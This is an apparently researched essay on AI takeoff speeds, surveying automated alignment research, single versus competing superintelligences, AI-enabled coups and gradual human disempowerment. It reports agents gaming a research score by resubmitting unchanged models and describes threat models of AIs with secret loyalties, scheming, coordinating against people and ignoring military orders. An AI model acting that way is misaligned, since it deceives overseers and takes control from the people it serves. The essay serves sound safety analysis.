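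So understanding is not keeping up with AI progress even at the present pace, at least where it depends on written reasoning. This weakens the case for the gradual scenario, since years of experience with AI don't automatically make it easier to understand. But gradual progress did let researchers compare a March baseline with September's results and discover the drop while people could still decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the ability to understand models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, and that the company is pacing its releases for that reason. A company could also give up an architecture that made its models unreadable, if it was willing to accept a less capable product.

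### Letting AI do the alignment research

If people can't keep up, perhaps AI could do the research that makes its successors safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its method's score, read the other agents' results and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

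The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

If training raised a model's good behaviour from 60% of the time to 80%, the method would score one half, because it closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, and they kept one further test hidden from the agents.

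On the hidden test, the agents' top method beat the original model for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 for a researcher.

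Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. Sonnet worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. In its best attempt, the model trained on its data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix. Sonnet's method used only about 2,400 examples.

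Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that all ten problems already had good tests, and an agent has nothing to work towards if a problem is too new or too rare for anyone to have written one.

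### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no reliable tests. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next is safe, meaning it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. People deploy the next generation if the risk looks low enough.

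This plan could fail even if no AI researcher tried to sabotage it. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so someone has to judge from safer experiments what it would do. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, so training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce research that looks right, and the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI might also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

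Combining correct results is difficult too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe model would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.01%. If all ten rely on the same assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as only one paper and the chance is still about 5%. Research by copies of one AI is especially likely to share assumptions.

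Other sciences usually find such errors eventually. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if people wrongly believe that a superintelligence is safe, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they could check this only if they were able to grade the harder tasks. Or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, perhaps by having two AIs debate it, but existing methods can't reliably combine the parts when the evidence is correlated.

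The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and deliberately chose problems they could measure. They found that AI can do much of the searching once people have defined the target, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about who defines the target and decides what a good score means.

Conitzer objects in principle to fully automating alignment research, and calls the idea close to a contradiction in terms. People's last alignment work would be creating the AI that takes over the research, and that AI would either be aligned or not. He doubts people could do that work well when they don't know which of his three levels to prepare for. He welcomes help from AI, and thinks some automated process would be better than nothing if someone started recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", or a desperate last attempt.

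### Where automated research matters most

Automated alignment research matters more in the sudden scenario, because human researchers would be too slow to do the work. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in six weeks, people would have to rely on automated research or go without. In a gradual takeoff it would be one method among several, and people could choose the targets, repeat the important experiments and turn each new failure into a test for the next round.

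Unfortunately, automated research is also more likely to work in a gradual takeoff. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it helped to align, and Bowkis and colleagues say the plan depends on a small gap at each step. In a sudden takeoff, the steps might be larger, or come too quickly for anyone to check one before the next began.

The experiments may also take too long. Chen and colleagues could try about 150 methods per problem because each needed only half an hour of training, but they expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days. If each trial took five days and five agents worked in parallel, 150 trials would take 150 days. A ten-year transition would leave enough time for that, but a six-week takeoff would allow only about 40 trials. More computers would allow more trials at once, but agents can't learn from a trial that hasn't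 finished. Capability research could still use quick tests, so the AI might improve much faster than the research meant to make it safe.

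## One dominant system or many competing ones

The faster AI improves, the more a head start is worth. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same rate, but one is three months behind the other. The gap between them is:

leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If one AI company is three months ahead of its rival, the size of its advantage depends on how fast capability grows. Its AI would be about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every year, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. The two companies would still compete for customers if the gap were small, but a large enough gap might let the leader, or its AI, do as it liked even if the rival objected.

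This calculation is the main reason to expect one system to dominate after a sudden takeoff and several to share power after a gradual one. But it leaves out what the leader can do with its lead and assumes the lead stays at three months while everything speeds up.

### What turns a lead into dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as an edge in technology and other resources big enough to make "complete world domination" possible. In his account, whether the leading project gets one depends on the size of its lead relative to the length of the takeoff. If projects are three months apart and a takeoff lasts six weeks, the first project finishes before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two overlap for almost all of it, and neither is likely to get far enough ahead to suppress the other.

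Better software alone is not enough for one system to dominate. If capability means the amount of AI labour that a given computer provides, a rival with eight times as many computers would cancel out an eightfold lead. The leader also needs a way to act on the world. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyber weapons and weapons nobody has thought of yet. An AI could write a cyber weapon using only its data centre, but someone has to build the drones, which gives a rival time to catch up.

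The leader must also keep its methods secret, or at least hard to copy, until it has acted. Copying can be slow even when secrets leak. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union did not explode its own bomb until four years after the first American test. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons during those years and did not rule the world, so even a large lead does not always bring dominance. A stolen AI model would be quicker to use than a stolen bomb design, because the thief would have a working copy and need only the computers to run it.

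*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that rivals would probably stay close, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody should therefore build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. On this view, as *Soft-hard takeoff* puts it, the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively. A lead of a few months would then bring dominance only if something important happened in that time, such as AI crossing a threshold for self-improvement.

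### Growth in one project or across an economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how much one project could achieve alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It sells very little and keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson thought the team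 fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought AI was different because an AI can redesign the system that does its thinking. He also expected each AI's improvements to stay within that AI. Two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in different ways, so neither could easily use the other's knowledge, let alone its changes to its own code. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and add it to the program. He therefore expected growth to compound inside one system, with little benefit to its rivals.

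Hanson summarised this as a claim that a single AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed this would take sixty doublings, or one every three hours, a rate far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would predict. Yudkowsky said his view was less extreme. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI had molecular manufacturing, and more after that. He thought his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented.

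Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether expecting a single winner could create one. Hanson warned that people can treat any big new technology as a total war, and will refuse to share it if they think others see it that way. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with some technologies, where one participant pulls ahead if nobody shares but nobody pulls ahead if everyone shares. He thought AI was more dangerous because, even if everyone shared everything up to some date, the next discovery could give whoever made it the option of taking over.

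Events since 2008 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Anyone can now download trained models from Hugging Face, and developers train new models on text generated by other models, which fits Hanson's picture of improvements that spread. But the leading systems are general ones that do many kinds of work, as Yudkowsky expected, and their developers keep the best versions to themselves for months, which is a little like UberTool. Hanson still disagrees with Yudkowsky. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports Hanson's view that a fast takeoff is highly unlikely to end the world.

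If Hanson is right about how improvements spread, even very fast progress would leave several strong competitors, and a sudden takeoff would be more likely to have a middling outcome and less likely to have a very good or very bad one. If Yudkowsky is right, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of the first system to take off.

### Dominance after a gradual takeoff

Gradual progress could also leave one actor in charge. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in technology could plausibly have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. If a gradual takeoff is similar but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and he considered leads of that length reasonably common. Nobody achieved this in the Industrial Revolution, he suggested, because spies had decades to steal secrets and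 a whole economy to steal them from. An AI company might have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

Kokotajlo later corrected this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, the rival finds 30 ideas a month, and every 360 ideas double an AI's capability. The leader is then three months ahead and 1.2 times as capable. Now suppose that shared discoveries make research twelve times as fast for everyone. The rival then finds 360 ideas a month, so the leader's 90 extra ideas put it only about a week ahead, and it is still only 1.2 times as capable.

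The leader could get 8 times ahead only if its private discoveries sped up too. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Thousands of firms that publish or sell their improvements would act like that wind, speeding up both projects. A company whose own AI does most of its research in secret would get ahead mainly through its own discoveries.

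Part of the original argument still holds. Kokotajlo thinks one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, with AI's help. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates, but he didn't think it was plausible for a company. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

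A single system therefore seems less likely to dominate after a gradual takeoff than after a sudden one, but it still could. The more likely this is, the more the gradual scenario's outcomes resemble the sudden scenario's, with fewer moderate outcomes and more very good or very bad ones.

### Attack, defence and lag

The gap between rivals may matter more than the speed of the takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, consider in a draft paper how many superintelligences to expect, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first AI to complete its takeoff tries to disable the second, and the second tries to set up a defence in time. The attack succeeds if:

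attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. Both have to go through a takeoff before they can act, so the length of the takeoff cancels out and makes no difference by itself.

With an attack time of 30 (in days, say), a defence time of 3 and a lag of 15, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that, with a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. With an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, a single winner is almost certain.

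They think attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs only one weakness in a computer network that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find most of them. But an AI might not attack if it would lose its trading partners by failing. An AI that faces many rivals, or doesn't know whether it is ahead, also has more reason to defend itself.

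The length of the takeoff cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. Speed can also affect the lag between them. If AI advances in unpredictable jumps, the first system to make one may have no rival for a long time. If many companies advance in small steps, the next system is never far behind. The lag would usually be shorter in a gradual takeoff, but one secretive project could still become dominant in a gradual takeoff, and several evenly matched projects could remain competitive through a sudden one.

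### If one system dominates

If one AI system dominates, the future depends on a single attempt at alignment. Good and bad outcomes are therefore both more likely, and middling ones less likely, than if many systems compete.

A dominant system with good goals could also end the race that produced it. Developers would no longer have to choose between testing their models and keeping up with rivals, so some bad or middling outcomes would become good. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this. He wanted the AI to work out what the whole human species would want on reflection and to act on whatever had the most coherent support, rather than on its builders' own values. Hanson replied that this would still be the builders' choice, and that many people would see the attempt as an act of war against them.

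Successful alignment could also serve the wrong people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Coups now require soldiers and officials who are willing to take part, and their reluctance protects everyone else. Advanced AI could remove that protection in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal only to them. For example, an army of robots might obey a head of state even when the orders were illegal.
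- Someone could give AI secret loyalties. A chief executive could order the AI that does a company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor until the armed forces were using one of them.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

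Each of these makes the others easier. People with the best AI are also best placed to hide a secret loyalty from auditors, whose AI is weaker. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if there is only one leading project, though still serious if there are several. Fast progress adds to the risk because, in the months between a model's first use inside a company and its release, insiders could have far more capable AI than outsiders, including the officials who are supposed to supervise the company.

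A coup would turn some cases of successful alignment into bad outcomes. In the worked example, the sudden scenario was 60% good and 30% bad. If coups spoiled one good outcome in ten, the scenario would be 54% good and 36% bad, and the ratio of good to bad would fall from 2 to 1.5. Coups might also raise the risk from misaligned AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

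### If many systems share power

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's third reason for preferring a slow takeoff is that it favours a multipolar outcome. Such an outcome would probably preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term, which would give people more time to work on safety. It would also depend less on any one system, so a treacherous turn by a single AI would do less damage. These advantages should turn some bad outcomes into middling ones and leave more time to reach good ones. Even so, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think multipolar outcomes are clearly better overall.

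Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many competing superintelligences are safer than one dominant one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a safe outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

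How much this helps depends on how many allies people need. The table below extends the example to twenty systems and shows the chance that enough of them are aligned, assuming each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Twenty, at least 2 needed | Twenty, at least 5 needed | Twenty, at least 11 needed | Twenty, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
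| 10% | 10% | 61% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99% | over 99% | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 36% |

When alignment usually fails, twenty systems are much better than one if people need two of them to be aligned, and worse if people need five. When alignment usually works, having more systems can't help much, because one system is already 95% safe. But having more can do great harm if a single hostile system could kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease, because then all twenty have to be aligned. It is also generous to assume that each system's alignment succeeds or fails independently. If every company used similar training methods, one flaw could affect all twenty systems, and the odds would be close to those for a single system.

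The systems might also side with one another against people. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems, which would turn middling outcomes into bad ones. Hanson expected AIs to keep enforcing some property rights to preserve peace among themselves. He thought even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty for people to live on. That outcome would be middling or good, depending on how much it matters that people are no longer in charge. Even without any agreement among the AIs, competition could erode human influence over decades.

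War is another danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long conflict between superintelligences could kill people as bystanders, and that if such conflicts were likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. Using the table's figures, if each system had a 10% chance of being aligned and people needed two allies, twenty systems would be safer than one unless war destroyed humanity in more than 84% of the cases in which people had enough allies. With a 60% chance and a majority needed, that threshold would be 21%.

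Rivals may also take dangerous risks without fighting. Zvi describes strategic competition as a likely reason for people to risk losing control of AI. A company that is three months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still release its model first, but a company that is one week ahead can't. Close competition could therefore use up the extra time that Cotton-Barratt and Ord hope a balance of power would provide, making bad outcomes more likely and good and middling ones less likely.

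Sharing AI more widely prevents a monopoly but gives more people the means to do harm. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that other laboratories, and eventually open models, will probably match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at an opportune moment, and might not need overwhelming force to seize power.

### Separating the effect of power from the effect of speed

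Suppose the speed of a takeoff affects the outcome only by changing whether one system or many hold power. For illustration, assume that a world with one dominant system has a 60% chance of a good outcome, a 5% chance of a middling one and a 35% chance of a bad one. Assume that a world with many systems has a 45% chance of a good outcome, a 45% chance of a middling one and a 10% chance of a bad one. The overall odds then depend on how likely one system is to dominate.

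| | Chance that one system dominates | Good | Middling | Bad | Good-to-bad ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | 80% | 57% | 13% | 30% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Gradual takeoff | 20% | 48% | 37% | 15% | 3.2 to 1 |
| Gradual takeoff, leading projects merged | 60% | 54% | 21% | 25% | 2.2 to 1 |

In the last row, a government has merged the leading companies into one project. AI improves no faster than in the row above, but the chance of a bad outcome rises from 15% to 25%, and the ratio loses most of its advantage over the sudden scenario's. The chance of a good outcome also rises, so on the earlier scale, where a good outcome is worth 100, a middling one 10 and a bad one −b, the merger would increase expected value only if b were below 44.

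Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. If they do centralise it, Forethought recommends designing the project to make a coup difficult. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to seize power.

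## How gradual progress could still end badly

Even if no company, government or AI system dominates the others, people as a whole could lose power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a jump in capability or a conspiracy among AIs. Companies, governments and individuals would gradually hand more work to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, until people no longer had much influence over their own future.

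### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people force them to, by voting out governments, striking and boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't function without people. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs living followers. Large institutions have always depended on people in this way, so it is easy to underestimate how much this dependence protects people.

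In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café serves its customers well because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. If AI can do those new tasks too, most of the money will stop going to workers.

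Competition may push managers to replace human staff with AI even when they would rather keep them. Rivals that let AI choose their suppliers and investments could decide faster, and an employer pays social contributions for a person but not for an AI. The expectation of automation could also speed it up, because students and employers have less reason to invest in years of training for a job that may disappear. Workers might not get much warning from their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

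People could become richer while losing influence over the economy. Suppose the economy doubles every five years for thirty years, while the share that goes to people falls from nearly all to 5%. People would be about three times as rich, but their spending would direct only 5% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if AI companies also bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. If those became ten times as expensive, people's income would buy only about a third as much of them as at the start.

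Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI could remove that limit by writing, spreading and even consuming culture in people's place. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models were trained on those posts, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. It did little damage, but it spread because models could easily reproduce it, not because it was useful to anyone.

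Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The same might be true of a government that relied on taxes from AI companies. It would depend on its citizens even less if, as in an AI-enabled coup, machines replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse its orders.

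### How one failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues object that the obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state. The payments would continue as long as the government was accountable to voters, but a government that no longer depended on its citizens for money would lose one of its main reasons to be accountable.

Other remedies have the same weakness. A government that protects people from harmful AI-generated propaganda gains more control over what they believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government increases the influence that propaganda can have on policy. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to prevent any government limits on AI.

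Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't solve this. One company's AI might maximise its profits and another's might win its lawsuits, both exactly as instructed, and the combined result could still be one nobody chose.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing its revenue to subsidise human work. But these rules would sacrifice some of AI's economic benefits, so companies would try to get around them, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues regard the rules mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

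Society could also collapse without first handing control to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a scenario by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they could leave it unable to withstand a shock it could once have absorbed.

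The probabilities people give for these outcomes are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to their extinction. That is ten times the median estimate for all extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Critch placed most of the risk in the 2030s and expected the last people to die in the 2040s. This is fast for a gradual process, so if he is right, people might not have many decades to respond.

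### When the measurements look good

AI could also do serious harm by achieving the wrong goal. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, warned that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, which is not always what they want. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI recommends better street lighting and patrols, and real crime falls. Once the easy gains run out, discouraging victims from reporting crimes may be an easier way to lower the figure than preventing crimes. As the AI gets better at lowering the figure, the figure becomes a worse measure of real crime.

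The city could in principle choose a better measure, but that becomes harder when AI also collects the evidence, explains it and advises on what to do next. In a discussion of his essay, Christiano said developers could probably stop AI from killing people by training it to take actions whose predicted results would look acceptable to people on video. But he thought the videos would still look fine after society had gone badly off course, because seeing what was wrong would by then require understanding facts too complicated for people.

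The essay also describes a more violent ending. Training can produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and those that succeed will spread unless people find and remove them. If such systems ran important institutions, the final breakdown could be sudden. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order and finding it ignored.

He didn't think this was the most likely future. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the period in which people lost control might be short, perhaps a year or two before AI transformed everything, so his account describes how people might lose control just before a sudden takeoff as well as during a gradual one.

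Approval ratings for chatbots are an early example of a measure that can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Some users had Claude write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and a few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. A company that trained its model on those ratings alone could make the problem worse while its approval ratings rose.

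The potential for harm also appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues say this may be because different people were giving feedback. Their evidence shows that people sometimes like being steered, which would make a gradual loss of control harder to resist. But it concerns individual conversations, so it does not show that people are losing influence over the economy or the state.

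### Competition among AI's descendants

Suppose the transition goes well at first. The early AIs treat people decently, defensive technology stays ahead of weapons, and everyone agrees to leave the Earth to people. Humanity could still lose within a lifetime if AIs kept creating new AIs, because those that put more effort into acquiring resources and building successors like themselves would become more common. If 1% of AIs doubled their numbers every year and the other 99% every two years, the fast-growing group would make up about half of all AIs after 13 years and 99% after 27, even if no AI ever changed its goals.

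Protecting people uses resources that an AI could spend on growth, so AIs that cared about people would tend to become rarer. This might not matter while the solar system had ample unused matter and energy, since even a selfish AI could expand elsewhere. Once these resources ran out, the Earth would be valuable, and the AIs that had agreed to protect it might no longer be strong enough to do so.

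Intelligent AIs might foresee this and agree to prevent it. They would have to act early, while most of them still cared about something that competition would destroy. If AIs thought and reproduced hundreds of times faster than people, a one-year delay could allow many generations of selection. They would also have to enforce the agreement everywhere, for as long as anyone could build a competitor. That would take about as much power as a single dominant system would have, and the result would be just as bad if the enforcer had the wrong goals.

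Hanson also expects competition to shape the distant future, but he is much more accepting of it. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. He calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep habits and ideals that don't help them survive. In a 2016 book, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise, he imagined an economy of human minds copied into computers, where competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

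Hanson replies to people who find such futures horrifying that preventing them would require extraordinary control over everyone and could prevent good changes along with bad ones. This is a serious objection to any permanent safeguard, but it doesn't show that the competition would end well. Whether the outcome would be bad depends partly on whether the descendants were conscious and had lives worth living, and competition guarantees neither.

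### Superhuman AI without an explosion

People could face all of this without an intelligence explosion. In 2023, leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an AI had reportedly solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famously hard questions in mathematics. Few people would call that an explosion, but if progress continued at the same rate, AI would surpass people in most fields, probably including much physical work, within a fairly small number of years. A slower takeoff would delay the time when people have to live alongside far more capable systems, but it wouldn't prevent it.

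Steady progress in AI could still change people's lives suddenly. Companies often ignore a technology until it is good enough to be worth the cost, then adopt it quickly. A profession could therefore go from mostly human to mostly automated in a few years, even if the takeoff lasted decades.

The risk grows whenever AI capabilities improve faster than the safeguards that limit them, even if both improve slowly. For example, suppose existing safeguards could handle AI twice as capable as today's. If capability then grew by 10% a year and safeguards improved by 8%, the safeguards would be adequate for another 38 years. If the rates were 100% and 80%, they would become inadequate in less than seven years.

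As Sienicki and Sienicki noted, though, a widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose AI would have to gain 50 points on the safeguards to overwhelm them, and it gains 20 points in the first decade and half as much in each decade after that. The gap would keep widening forever, but never by more than 40 points in total. A forecast of failure therefore needs an estimate of the safety margin as well as the trend.

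### Whether people would push back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of politics. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and people put up little resistance as they move towards catastrophe. Historically, people have reacted to what they believe a technology is doing to them. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. American screenwriters have already demanded protective rules on AI. Many of the other workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the textile workers of the industrial revolution.

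Resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. Those workers could at least withhold labour that employers still needed. A strike would be less effective in an economy that ran without workers, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they began. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, before most of the harm is visible.

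Jedlička expects people whose jobs and incomes depend on AI to form a powerful bloc that fights to keep it, with displaced workers on the other side. Their conflict might lead to a compromise that kept people in charge, or it might itself become the catastrophe. Jedlička also thinks fear of AI's coming effects could disrupt society before those effects occur.

Countries would probably also respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, but a few countries that kept people in important roles could show others how to do it, if they survived competition with countries that had automated more.

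Slow adoption is another reason for optimism. Most people now use AI daily, but so far their working lives look much the same, and productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. If change continues at this pace, legislatures and courts could treat AI much as they treated electricity or cars, writing rules as harms appear and requiring backups for essential services so that failures stay small.

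This ordinary process of adjustment could achieve a lot over several decades, but it relies on people still running the courts, regulators and legislatures. If those institutions gradually handed their work to AI, slow adoption would only delay the loss of control.

AI could also make institutions stronger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI delegates to represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow, and using AI to better forecast a policy's effects. A tenant who can't afford a human lawyer, for instance, might be able to use an AI one to challenge a landlord who can. The tenant would gain less if the landlord had a better AI. These tools protect people only if access to them is fairly equal and the AIs act in the interests of the people they represent.

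### Which losses people could reverse

Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating work to AI doesn't meet that definition by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it, or change the laws it operates under.

A functioning legislature could reverse a tax or a rule about AI ownership within a year or two. Lost skills would take longer to recover. If a profession stopped training new members and 4% left each year, only 44% would remain after twenty years, many of them near retirement. Training replacements could take another decade, during which people would still have to rely on AI. Automating armies and police forces might be the hardest change to reverse, because those forces could stop anyone trying to remove them.

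In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By that point, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could prevent anyone from undoing the change. So an arrangement that people could easily have ended when it was small might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argued in reply to Christiano's essay that a partial loss of control is unlikely to last. He reasoned that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo earlier harms, such as social media feeds that manipulate users into clicking. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He allowed one exception, a world where AI has taken over some countries, people still govern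 others, and neither side can defeat the other.

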